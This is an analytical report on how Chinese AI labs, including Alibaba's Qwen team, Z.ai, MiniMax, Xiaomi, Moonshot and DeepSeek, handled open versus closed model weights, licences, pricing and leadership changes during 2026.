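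At about 1 p.m. on 4 March, Alibaba called an emergency meeting of Tongyi Lab, the research lab that included the Qwen team. Liu Dayiheng, who led Qwen's work on reinforcement learning, put the team's questions to Wu and other executives. In *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, Cheng lists the subjects as a planned reorganisation, the arrival of a researcher from Google DeepMind, the plans for future models, and resources. The reports of the meeting don't mention open weights, though the topic may have come up under plans for future models.

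The executives said they were expanding the team, not cutting it. Jiang Fang, the chief people officer, admitted that they had explained the changes badly.

### Wu's promise on open source

Wu accepted Lin's resignation in an email to staff on 5 March. He told them that Alibaba would keep its open-source strategy, spend more on research and hire more top researchers. He also set up a task force to direct resources from across the company to model development. He ran it with Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, and Wu Zeming, the group's chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026).

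English-language reports differ on how strongly Wu committed himself. Li (2026) wrote in *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up* that Alibaba would "continue to adhere" to the strategy. The Decoder, relying on The Information, wrote that the company planned to "double down" on it.

Neither version includes a promise to publish the weights of any particular model. Alibaba's strategy had long included both open and closed models, so Wu could withhold Plus's weights in April and still say he had kept his word, as long as some open models followed. But developers who had just downloaded a 397-billion-parameter flagship could reasonably have expected the next flagship to be open too.

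### The Alibaba Token Hub

On 16 March Wu announced a new business group, the Alibaba Token Hub, which he would lead himself. PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy* lists the five units in it:

- Tongyi Lab, which trains the models
- the model-as-a-service business, which sells access to them
- the Qwen unit, which makes the consumer assistant
- Wukong, a new unit building a work platform for companies
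- a unit that tries out new AI applications

Wu gave the group one mission, to "create tokens, deliver tokens and apply tokens." The people who trained Qwen now had the same boss as the people who sold it, so the division that published the weights also lost any sales that an open release displaced.

Wu's own explanation to investors was that agents required "tight integration between the application and model" (Modern Retail, 2026). According to MarketBeat, management added that more of the training data would come from how customers use the products.

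That is a reason to prefer hosted models, although Wu did not present it as one. If an agent runs on Alibaba's servers, the company can see where the agent gets stuck and train the next model to do better. Alibaba learns nothing automatically from an agent running on someone else's computer. Outside developers do give feedback on open models, and Cheng reported that their responses had helped the Qwen team improve its early models quickly. But developers choose what to report, and they are unlikely to send Alibaba a full record of a failed task.

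Alibaba also had a practical reason to combine the units. Separate teams held their own chips, so the company was using only about half its computing capacity during the Lunar New Year holiday, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's April article on the overhaul.

### Zhou Jingren takes over

Zhou Jingren temporarily took over Lin's duties. On 8 April Wu turned Tongyi Lab into a full business unit under Zhou and made him the company's chief AI architect, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026). Li Feifei replaced Zhou as chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud.

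Zhou already ran Tongyi Lab before he took over the division, and Lin had reported to him since 2022. In April the Financial Times described Zhou as a "business veteran" whom Alibaba had brought in to lead the division, but an engineer who had worked with him called him "highly technical" in the same article.

Zhou was not known as an opponent of open models. In Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), he spoke of stimulating the growth of the open-source community. In Caixin's *The Alibaba Engineer Behind Qwen Who Walked Away* (2026), insiders said that Zhou had defined the open-source strategy and that Lin was not solely responsible for it. They may have wanted to play down the loss of Lin, but if they were right, Zhou oversaw both the open releases of 2025 and the closures of April 2026, which would suggest that the closures had more to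 do with a change in Alibaba's priorities than with the change in personnel.

Zhou controlled the models only until June, when Wu put the model unit into Token Foundry, a new organisation he oversaw directly. Dou (2026) reported in *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit* that Zhou became chief scientist and would set up an institute for long-term research.

| Period in 2026 | Head of the unit that trains Qwen | Head of the Qwen team |
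|---|---|---|
| Until 4 March | Zhou Jingren | Lin Junyang |
| March to June | Zhou Jingren | Zhou Jingren, temporarily |
| June to September | Eddie Wu | No permanent head |
| From late September | Eddie Wu | Liu Dayiheng |

A commentary by 正见TrueView, *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026), argued that each of Zhou's promotions gave him a grander title and less operational control. Alibaba denied rumours that he had left.

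### The dispute over the cost of open models

The Financial Times gave the fullest account of a dispute about openness. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the paper that disagreements over strategy had led to the departures. Senior managers had been pressing Lin about the large resources his team spent on training open models. The pressure grew around the Lunar New Year, when MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models better than Qwen at coding, where demand was growing fast.

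An unnamed insider complained that Lin's team cared too much about benchmarks and that open source "doesn't provide value for the cloud business". The insider said Zhou would align model development with Alibaba's revenue goals. Alibaba declined to comment.

The same person said that Alibaba would continue to release advanced open models in some areas, and the company released two capable open Qwen3.6 models within two weeks. Alibaba continued to lead its launch announcements with benchmark scores despite the complaint about benchmarks.

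LatePost described the same tension at the time of the resignations in March, whereas an article published in April could have been influenced by the closures. According to Geopolitechs' account of the LatePost report, people inside Alibaba worried that open models were reducing API sales, and some executives thought Qwen3.5 was "half-finished". CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) also reported in early March that Alibaba was trying to work out how much its open releases affected those sales. So the company was reconsidering open release before Lin left, or at the latest as he was leaving.

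### Other explanations for Lin's departure

Most of the March reports put more emphasis on a reorganisation. Qwen had become nearly a complete AI lab within Tongyi Lab, with its own teams for pre-training, post-training and computing infrastructure. It built models for language, code, images and speech, and some of this duplicated other Tongyi teams' work. Qwen had once proposed merging with the Wan team, and developed Qwen-Image itself after the proposal failed.

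Tongyi Lab planned to divide Qwen by function, putting its pre-training, post-training and image staff into separate groups with their counterparts from the rest of the lab. This could reduce duplication. But Lin had argued for a year that people working on different stages of training should collaborate more closely, and he wanted Qwen to control its own infrastructure. The plan went against his technical views and left him with fewer people to manage.

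Li reported that an insider gave China Daily a milder account, saying that Qwen had become a company-wide project, that Alibaba wanted to recruit more senior researchers, and that Lin's responsibilities had to change.

One of those recruits was Zhou Hao, who had worked on Gemini at Google DeepMind and joined Alibaba in January. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) reported that Zhou Jingren had recruited him and that he would answer directly to Zhou Jingren, not to Lin. On the day of the resignations, Willison understood that Alibaba had put the new researcher in charge of Qwen, but he could not confirm it. Cheng found that Zhou Hao's formal role was still under discussion, although staff expected him to run post-training, which was Yu's job. Zhou Hao's arrival therefore explains Yu's departure more directly than Lin's.

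Shortages of computing power and staff were another grievance. Cheng put the core Qwen team at just over 100 people and ByteDance's equivalent, Seed, at nearly 2,000. Caixin's digest gives 1,500 for ByteDance and 600 for all of Tongyi Lab. At the emergency meeting, employees asked why start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while their own team didn't have enough. Zhou Jingren said there were historical reasons and that the company was working on a plan.

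Lin had been worried about resources before he left. In January he put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within three to five years at about 20%, partly because of the gap in investment.

These explanations are compatible, since a team short of chips has to justify how it uses them, and managers who doubted the value of open models had less reason to give it more. There is stronger evidence for the reorganisation than for a quarrel about openness, because Alibaba's executives acknowledged the reorganisation in front of staff. The reorganisation also gave Lin an immediate reason to resign, whereas the argument about costs had apparently been going on for some time. 36Kr confirmed that Lin had submitted his resignation himself, despite rumours that Alibaba had forced him out.

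Lin has since started a company in Shanghai, Pragmatik Labs, with money from Tencent, two venture capital firms and a state fund (Dina, *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money*, 2026). It plans to build agents for office work and for robots. He said that artificial general intelligence should ultimately solve practical problems and create value, according to APPSO's *前千问负责人林俊旸杀回来了* (2026). This is close to what Alibaba's managers were asking of Qwen, and it suggests that Lin cared about more than benchmarks and free downloads.

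### Whether his departure led to the closures

The timing is consistent with Lin's departure contributing to the change. The last large general model that Alibaba released under him, in February, was open, and the first one after he left was closed. Lin had been central to the open releases since 2024, and without him the Qwen team had less influence in any argument about publishing Plus.

But Alibaba had also kept some earlier models closed while Lin was there. It withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in September 2025, when he was in charge, and Li credits him with leading the model's development. Qwen2.5-Max was closed too, as was Qwen-Image-2.0, launched a month before he resigned. Either Lin accepted that Alibaba would sell some of its best models, or his superiors overruled him.

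The release dates don't show who made the decision. Qwen3.5-Omni came out 26 days after Lin's announcement, so his team had probably done most of the work on it before he left. Alibaba could still have decided as late as launch day whether to publish the weights.

Later events point to Wu, who was chief executive throughout. Alibaba opened its flagship in August, after Lin had left and Zhou Jingren had stopped running the models, and closed the next one in November. By then Liu Dayiheng was in charge of Qwen. He first appeared publicly in the job on 22 September, after running pre-training, post-training and coding in the months since Lin left, according to 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026). Alibaba had given one person several of the functions it had planned to separate in March, which was closer to what Lin had wanted.

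## Closed variants, delayed releases and restrictive licences at Z.ai, MiniMax and Xiaomi

Alibaba was the largest Chinese company to close AI models in spring 2026, but not the first. Z.ai, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, launched a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo, on 15 March, two weeks before Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni.

Z.ai, its rival MiniMax and the phone and car maker Xiaomi wanted to earn money from their models while publishing most of the weights. Z.ai kept one variant closed, MiniMax restricted commercial use in its licence, and Xiaomi sold access to a model before publishing the weights. By the end of the year, Z.ai and MiniMax were combining these methods.

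| Model | Weights | Who has to pay or ask permission |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5-Turbo | Closed | Everyone pays Z.ai |
| GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash | Open, MIT | Nobody |
| GLM-5.3 | Open, own licence | Hosts with revenue above $10 billion |
| GLM-5.4 | Promised | Everyone pays, until Z.ai publishes the weights |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open, own licence | All commercial users |
| MiniMax M3 | Open, own licence | Businesses whose products earn more than $20 million a year |
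| MiMo-V2-Pro | Closed | Everyone pays Xiaomi |
| MiMo-V2.5 and V2.5-Pro | Open, MIT | Nobody |

### GLM-5-Turbo, the closed variant

In February 2026 Z.ai published GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, under the MIT licence. It did not publish the weights of GLM-5-Turbo, a version tuned for agents such as OpenClaw, but said that Turbo's capabilities and findings would go into the next open model. VentureBeat pointed out that this was not a promise to publish Turbo's weights.

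Customers could run GLM-5 themselves or get it from several hosts, including Fireworks and Together. Only Z.ai ran Turbo, even for customers who reached it through OpenRouter. Turbo's initial price on OpenRouter, in March, was $0.96 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens, slightly less than GLM-5. By April it was $1.20 and $4.00, which was 20% more than GLM-5 for input and 25% more for output. The March prices were exactly 20% lower than the April prices, so they were probably a launch discount.

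Turbo did seem more reliable. On OpenRouter, 0.67% of its attempts to use other software failed, compared with 2.33% to 6.41% for GLM-5, depending on the host. Z.ai's tuning may explain part of that difference. But the GLM-5 hosts all started from the same weights, and the worst had nearly three times the error rate of the best, so some of Turbo's advantage may have come from how Z.ai ran it.

### GLM-5.1 and after

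Z.ai published its next open model, GLM-5.1, on 7 April, five days after Alibaba released the closed Qwen3.6-Plus. It had 754 billion parameters and again came under the MIT licence. Z.ai reported a score of 58.4 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with the 57.3 that Alibaba reported two weeks later for its closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. Alibaba's model scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 65.4 to 63.5. The companies ran their own tests, so these small differences mean little, but GLM-5.1 was roughly as good at coding as Alibaba's closed model, and developers could download it.

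Z.ai built GLM-5.1 to work on a single task for up to eight hours. That fits the company's promise to reuse what it had learned from Turbo, though outsiders can't tell which improvements came from that model.

Z.ai also raised its prices. VentureBeat's April article lists GLM-5.1 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. The reported 10% increase matches only the output price, and only when compared with Turbo. Compared with GLM-5, the previous open flagship, input cost 40% more and output 37.5% more. Customers could look for a cheaper host, but few could run the model themselves, because it takes up about 1.5 terabytes of memory at two bytes per weight.

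In mid-June Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open model, also under the MIT licence, and advertised it as having "no regional limits", according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The company's shares jumped. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, linked the release to Chinese companies' efforts to attract users put off by rising American prices. Z.ai's coding subscription cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. Investors may have been responding to the model's quality rather than its free weights, but they evidently didn't think giving the weights away would ruin the business.

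Z.ai also released the weights of its next fast model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in August, when it revealed that this was the model it had been testing anonymously as Ox Alpha (TechNode, *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights*, 2026). Flash has 321 billion parameters, less than half as many as the full GLM-5.3, which came out under a stricter licence. noze's *GLM-5.3* lists 441,348 downloads of Flash by 2 September, compared with 94,403 for the larger model.

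Z.ai did not consistently keep its fast variants closed and its flagships open. It launched its latest flagship, GLM-5.4, as a hosted model on 23 November and said it planned to release the weights "responsibly", according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

### MiniMax's licence for M2.7

MiniMax published the weights of M2.7, a model for coding and office work, on 11 April, according to NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026). Anyone could download them, but the licence prohibits commercial use without prior written permission from MiniMax.

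MiniMax (2026) defines commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This includes paid products that use the model, commercial use of an API that serves it, and any commercial use of fine-tuned versions. Companies with permission to use the model commercially must also display "Built with MiniMax M2.7". Individuals can run the model for free on their own machines, including to write software. Universities and non-profit organisations can use it for non-commercial research and teaching. An appendix lists banned uses, including military use.

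MiniMax at first called this a "modified MIT" licence, which was misleading, since the MIT licence allows commercial use. Ryan Lee of MiniMax admitted this in a discussion on the company's Hugging Face page and said he had changed the name. One user had found a draft with much milder terms in the page's history, dated six hours before the release.

Lee gave poor hosting as the main reason for the restriction. Companies were offering models under MiniMax's name that performed noticeably worse than the originals. Some had compressed the weights too heavily or used the wrong format for conversations, and others had quietly substituted a different model. Lee wrote that users then blamed MiniMax.

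The complaint is believable, given how much GLM-5's error rates varied between hosts. But Lee also said the licence was an attempt to balance open-source values with "business sustainability". The licence lets MiniMax decide which companies can compete with its own API, which would be useful to the company even if every host ran the model without errors.

Lee said people at MiniMax had disagreed about whether to open the model at all, and that this licence was the best he could get. He warned that a hostile reaction would make it harder for him to argue for the next open release.

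### The critics' answer

The most practical objection was that MiniMax should enforce its trademark, rather than restrict the licence, if the problem was bad service under its name. Users argued that it could let anyone run the weights but allow only hosts that met a certain standard to call the result MiniMax. The standard might, for example, limit compression or require the full context length. Customers would then know what they were getting, and a company using M2.7 for its own work would not need permission.

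A trademark would be a good answer to the complaint about hosts. The licence stops careless hosts from selling bad copies, but it also stops small businesses from running excellent ones. However, a trademark would not protect MiniMax's income from a competent competitor that offered the same model under another name.

Users also disagreed about what the licence covered. One argued that a hobbyist who used M2.7 to fix a bug in Linux would breach the licence, because businesses use Linux. That seems exaggerated, since the restrictions apply to the model and its derivatives, and the full text expressly allows personal use for coding. But the copy that users discussed on the forum doesn't contain that permission, so MiniMax may have added it in response to complaints.

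It is less clear how the licence applies to a company that uses the model internally, since it isn't selling access but its purpose is obviously commercial. Lee said that businesses might not have to pay, depending on how they used the model, and asked them to write to the lab. Several users replied that they needed clear terms and couldn't rely on an employee's assurances.

Another discussion on MiniMax's page was angrier. One user called the model "source available with a leash", while others thought it absurd to complain about an expensive model that MiniMax was giving away for research. A more moderate user predicted that the terms would limit adoption and pointed to Google, which used a restrictive licence for Gemma 3 but switched to Apache for Gemma 4.

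MiniMax had no obvious way to see how people used M2.7 on their own computers, so in practice the licence mainly affected companies that checked its terms and hosts that advertised the model publicly.

### Charging only larger businesses

MiniMax dropped its blanket restriction on commercial use after one generation of its main model. The licence for the next main model, M3, requires authorization only if the products or services that use the model bring in more than $20 million a year. MiniMax still reserved the right to charge its largest users. Smaller commercial users have to send a single notice and display the words "Built with MiniMax M3". One user asked the company to apply the new licence to M2.7 as well.

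MiniMax's terms vary by model. Music 3, which generates music, also has a $20 million threshold, but it applies to the whole company's revenue, according to Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing*. A large company with a small product could therefore use M3 without permission but not Music 3. Comfy, which makes ComfyUI, sells commercial licences on MiniMax's behalf, either for a fixed monthly fee or on annual terms based on volume. It doesn't publish the prices.

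MiniMax built Music 3 on Qwen3-8B, an open model that Alibaba released for free under the Apache licence. The licence allows MiniMax to charge large companies for Music 3.

Another MiniMax model, H3, drew complaints that developers in the European Union, the United States, Britain and South Korea needed a separate licence even to download it.

Other labs adopted narrower restrictions aimed at hosts. Willison (2026) noted in July that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement with any company that sells hosted access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue. In August Z.ai added a clause to the licence for GLM-5.3 that requires hosts above a much higher threshold, $10 billion, to pass a Z.ai security review before they use the model commercially. The clause doesn't apply to companies that build GLM-5.3 into a finished product, or to services that only pass requests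 on to another host.

noze concluded that for a business of normal size the licence works like the MIT one. The clause does apply to the biggest cloud companies, including Amazon and Alibaba. Z.ai calls the check a security review, but a threshold based on revenue is an odd way to find insecure hosts, since a small host with no safeguards at all is exempt. Z.ai also decides what the review covers and how to conduct it, which gives the company something to bargain with.

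In October Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, began offering GLM-5.3 and sharing revenue with Z.ai based on usage, 第一财经 reported. Z.ai's shares rose more than 5%. The clause may not have led to the agreement, because Amazon might have wanted Z.ai's technical help anyway. Still, Z.ai was earning money from Amazon's hosting of its open model, and a plain MIT licence would not have required Amazon to share that revenue. Z.ai also gained a way to sell abroad without building its own sales network.

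### Xiaomi's delayed weights

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash as an open model under the MIT licence, then kept the more capable MiMo-V2-Pro closed, along with a multimodal model and a speech model. Before launching V2-Pro, it tested an early version anonymously on OpenRouter as "Hunter Alpha". According to Xiaomi, the model processed more than a trillion tokens and topped the daily rankings for several days.

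Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI work, said the company intended to open a variant of V2-Pro but gave no date, according to *Xiaomi MiMo*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. On 28 April, Xiaomi instead opened V2-Pro's successor, V2.5-Pro, publishing its weights and those of MiMo-V2.5 with no restrictions on commercial use or further training. V2.5-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*.

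V2-Pro was on sale by 7 April, when VentureBeat included it in a price comparison, so developers waited at least three weeks for an open Pro model. Xiaomi reset the usage of customers who had subscribed before 21 April, which suggests that the hosted version of V2.5-Pro came out around then, only about a week before the weights.

Anyone with enough hardware can now run V2.5-Pro, or sell access to it, without paying Xiaomi, but the model needs about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per weight.

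### How much a short delay is worth

Z.ai and MiniMax also sold access to new models before publishing the weights.

| Model | Hosted version | Weights | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | About 21 April | 28 April | About a week |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 25 August | 11 days |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 19 October | 23 October | 4 days |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Promised without a date | Not known |

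A delay this short can protect only a small part of a model's sales unless demand is concentrated at launch. GLM-5.3 was Z.ai's newest flagship for 101 days, and Z.ai was the only source of the model for about 11% of that time. But launch demand can be heavy. *MiniMax M3.1 Flash 开源模型权重，总参数 428B* (杨, 2026) reports that M3.1 Flash processed more than 100 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours. The delay also gives a lab time to sign up subscribers who may stay after other hosts get the model.

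Despite its complaints in April, MiniMax used the four days to prepare other companies to host M3.1 Flash. When it released the weights, it announced that Together AI, Fireworks, Nebius and several other hosts would offer the model from the first day. It had also worked with chip companies, including Huawei, Nvidia and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. Preparing hosts in advance should prevent some of the faults Lee had described, such as using the wrong conversation format, without restricting what other users can do.

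Z.ai said it delayed GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed two weeks to test and strengthen the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, it evaluated the model with selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI analysis, contrasted this temporary precaution with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks.

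An eleven-day delay may be enough to fix some of the flaws testers find, but users can still remove the safeguards once they have the weights. By 2 September people had made compressed versions that run on less powerful hardware. Whatever the company's motive, the delay gave defenders a short head start and Z.ai eleven days without competition from other hosts.

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in more stages. It first offered the model to its Coding Plan subscribers, many of whom got a 50% larger usage allowance, and said the regular API would follow after a safety evaluation. It said the weights would come after "necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*).

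The API delay kept few people out. Willison bought a subscription and found that its key also worked with the regular API, so he could send GLM-5.4 requests from his own software on launch day. Other subscribers could presumably have done the same. The delay was an effective way to sell subscriptions, but a weak barrier if Z.ai was worried about dangerous uses.

Z.ai opened the regular API for GLM-5.4 on 2 December at the same price as the previous model, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). The model runs some of its layers several times for each token, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. Z.ai says it is as capable as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is right, the weights would be especially useful to people who run their own models, because they could get the performance of a much larger model without needing the memory to store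 one.

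## Labs that published their largest models, and those that never did

The Chinese start-ups Moonshot AI and DeepSeek published the weights of their largest models in April 2026, while Alibaba was closing its own, and kept doing so for the rest of the year. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Baidu and ByteDance sold their main language models only as services, but both were already doing so before April, so they weren't following Alibaba.

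### Kimi K2.6

Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin co-founded in 2023, started with a closed model, Kimi. It attracted so few users that Moonshot decided to publish the weights of later versions, according to the newsletter Interconnected. The open models made the company known in Silicon Valley. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI coding company Cursor had used Kimi to help build its own coding agent.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, the same day Alibaba released its closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. K2.6 had 1.1 trillion parameters, and anyone could download it. According to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's April article on the closures, Moonshot raised its API prices by 58% that week. K2.6 cost $0.95 per million input tokens, so the earlier price would have been about $0.60.

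Moonshot did not control who ran K2.6 in April, so the same reader wasn't quite right to describe the strategy as open weights for distribution and "closed inference for margin". Moonshot's licences required only that very large businesses display the model's name. For K2.5, the rule covered products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, according to the developer site BestHub. Any host could sell K2.6 for less than Moonshot did and keep all the money.

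BestHub blamed the stricter licences that several labs adopted on competition from the cloud businesses of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu, which were selling cheap coding plans based on open models.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on its own platform on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. At first K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

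Xinhua put K3's API price at a third of Claude Fable 5's. According to Fortune's figures, it was slightly less than a third for output tokens, and prices varied widely among open Chinese models.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Open from 27 July | $15.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Open | $0.87 |

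Output from K3 cost nearly four times as much as the same amount from K2.6, which had cost $4.00. Moonshot could charge that much because K3 was close to the best American models and because the company had changed the licence.

### The K3 licence

The Kimi K3 License lets anyone run, modify and sell copies of the model, but it restricts "Model as a Service", which means giving other people access to the model, for example through an API, in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data.

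If a company in this business has had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The limit counts revenue from all products across the whole corporate group, so a cloud company can't stay under it by limiting its K3 sales. Interconnected called the threshold "comically low", since almost every platform that resells models is above it.

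Most other users don't need an agreement with Moonshot. A bank with billions in revenue can run K3 for its own staff, and a software company can build it into a feature of an app. Companies that only pass requests on to another host don't need an agreement either. As before, very large products must display the model's name, unless they get K3 from Moonshot or a host it has certified.

Moonshot had called its K2 licence "modified MIT". Willison noted that the company did not use that name for K3's licence and consistently described the model as "open weight" rather than open source.

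On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven hosts offering K3 on OpenRouter, most at the same $3 per million input tokens. A host that owes Moonshot a share of its sales has less room to undercut the others than it would under a permissive licence, although a shortage of suitable chips could also have discouraged price cuts.

Hosts can also add their own restrictions. Databricks, an American data company, offers Kimi models under terms that describe them as proprietary and forbid customers from using the models or their output to build competing AI. The K3 licence contains no such ban, so customers could avoid it by downloading K3 instead of renting Kimi from Databricks.

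### How Moonshot earns money

Moonshot sells API access, subscriptions to its apps and coding tool, and now licences to companies that host its models. Its engineers also help companies install the models, according to the investment research firm Sacra. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026) suggests that businesses using the API bring in most of its revenue.

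Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was $200 million in April and $300 million in June, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) reported that it passed $1 billion in August and that Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. These figures all come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and Moonshot had a reason to leak favorable ones because it was raising money.

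August was also the first full month in which anyone could download K3, the start-up's flagship model. Publishing the weights didn't keep paying customers away, though a closed K3 might have earned more. The three-year-old company was earning more than 40% as much as Alibaba's model and application services, which had a run rate of about $2.4 billion that month.

Moonshot also sought income from K3 when it ran on other companies' servers. In August it was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from the model, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. At 30%, if a host charged $15 per million output tokens, Moonshot would get $4.50 without using its own chips, more than customers had paid for that much output from K2.6.

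The talks were at an early stage. One unresolved question was how to audit token use, because the host counts the tokens, and Moonshot would have to trust that count or inspect the host's records. Reuters reported that Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with smaller platforms.

None of this shows that Moonshot makes a profit. It raised more than $2 billion in May and was seeking more at a $50 billion valuation in September, when it also reportedly filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing (TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026)). Alibaba is one of its investors, so it gains something from K3's success even though K3 competes with Qwen.

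### Why giving K3 away costs little

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect said on a podcast with Nathan Lambert, *Open models recap*, that just loading them takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page in Dell's section of Hugging Face lists a B300 server as the compatible machine.

By a rough calculation, renting a server to run K3 would save money only for heavy users. Morph's *DeepSeek V4 Quick Reference* lists a server with eight B200 chips at $53.52 an hour, or about $38,500 for a 30-day month. B200s have less memory than B300s, and a machine big enough for K3 would probably cost more. Moonshot now charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3's successor, which is the same size. At those prices, a coding agent's request with 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 4.5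 cents, so the monthly rent would pay for about 856,000 such requests, or 28,500 a day.

An office of ten programmers won't get near that number. A company with several hundred might, and could save money by running its own server if one machine could handle the busiest hours. Cheaper rates for repeated input and the wages of the people who maintain the server would both raise the break-even point further.

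Moonshot therefore loses few small customers by publishing the weights, and the licence lets it charge the large hosts. It also had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted K3. It paused new sign-ups during the launch, and Lambert described its API as "totally broken". When another host serves a customer Moonshot would have turned away, Moonshot's 30% share is money it would not otherwise have earned.

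Alibaba owns a large cloud, so it can serve many more of the customers itself and would lose more sales by releasing an open flagship.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched its next flagship, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. It is K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November, and they were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

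Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no earlier open-weight model had scored so well against the best closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

The new input and output prices were both a third lower than K3's. Moonshot also introduced a "Highspeed" version that runs two to three times as fast for twice the price. Speed depends partly on the host's machines and software, so a company can sell it even when customers already have the weights.

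Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. Z.ai had instead delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to strengthen the model's controls. Teaching a model a skill it never learned is harder than removing its refusals, but someone with the weights and enough computing power could still do it.

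### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, four days after Alibaba's closed Max preview. It published the weights of both versions immediately.

| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Download | 865 gigabytes | 160 gigabytes |

Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4* that DeepSeek V4 Pro was then the largest open-weight model, and it remained so until K3. It was also DeepSeek's first model with more than a trillion parameters, according to Chang (2026) in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. Pro and Flash can both handle a million tokens of context. Lambert said in July that Flash was much more popular than Pro.

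DeepSeek's V4 has a standard MIT licence, according to SemiAnalysis, which cites DeepSeek's own page for the model. Amazon or Alibaba could host V4 without asking or paying DeepSeek. These terms are more permissive than Moonshot's, and they make DeepSeek's business harder to explain.

DeepSeek also charged very little for its own service. The Decoder contrasted V4's launch with rivals that were raising prices and capping use. But after an August change, V4-Pro's output cost $1.98 per million tokens at off-peak times, according to Morph, more than double the price Fortune had listed in July. That was still about a fifth of what Moonshot charges for K3.1 Pro.

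Morph's figures for V4 Flash show how a host can make money at such prices. Morph estimates that a rented server produces tokens for about $0.12 per million when fully busy and $0.40 when busy 30% of the time. A company running the model just for its own office probably can't keep a server busy all day, so it may pay more to run the free model itself than to use a hosted version. Morph benefits from this argument because it sells access to the model, but the arithmetic is sound.

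DeepSeek continued to publish its updates. A new V4-Pro was at first available only through an API in August, and Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, could not tell whether the weights would follow. DeepSeek released them soon afterwards, and Willison updated the post. The company released V4.1 Flash around 10 September, according to DoNews' *月之暗面Kimi K3驱动年收冲刺20亿美元* (2026).

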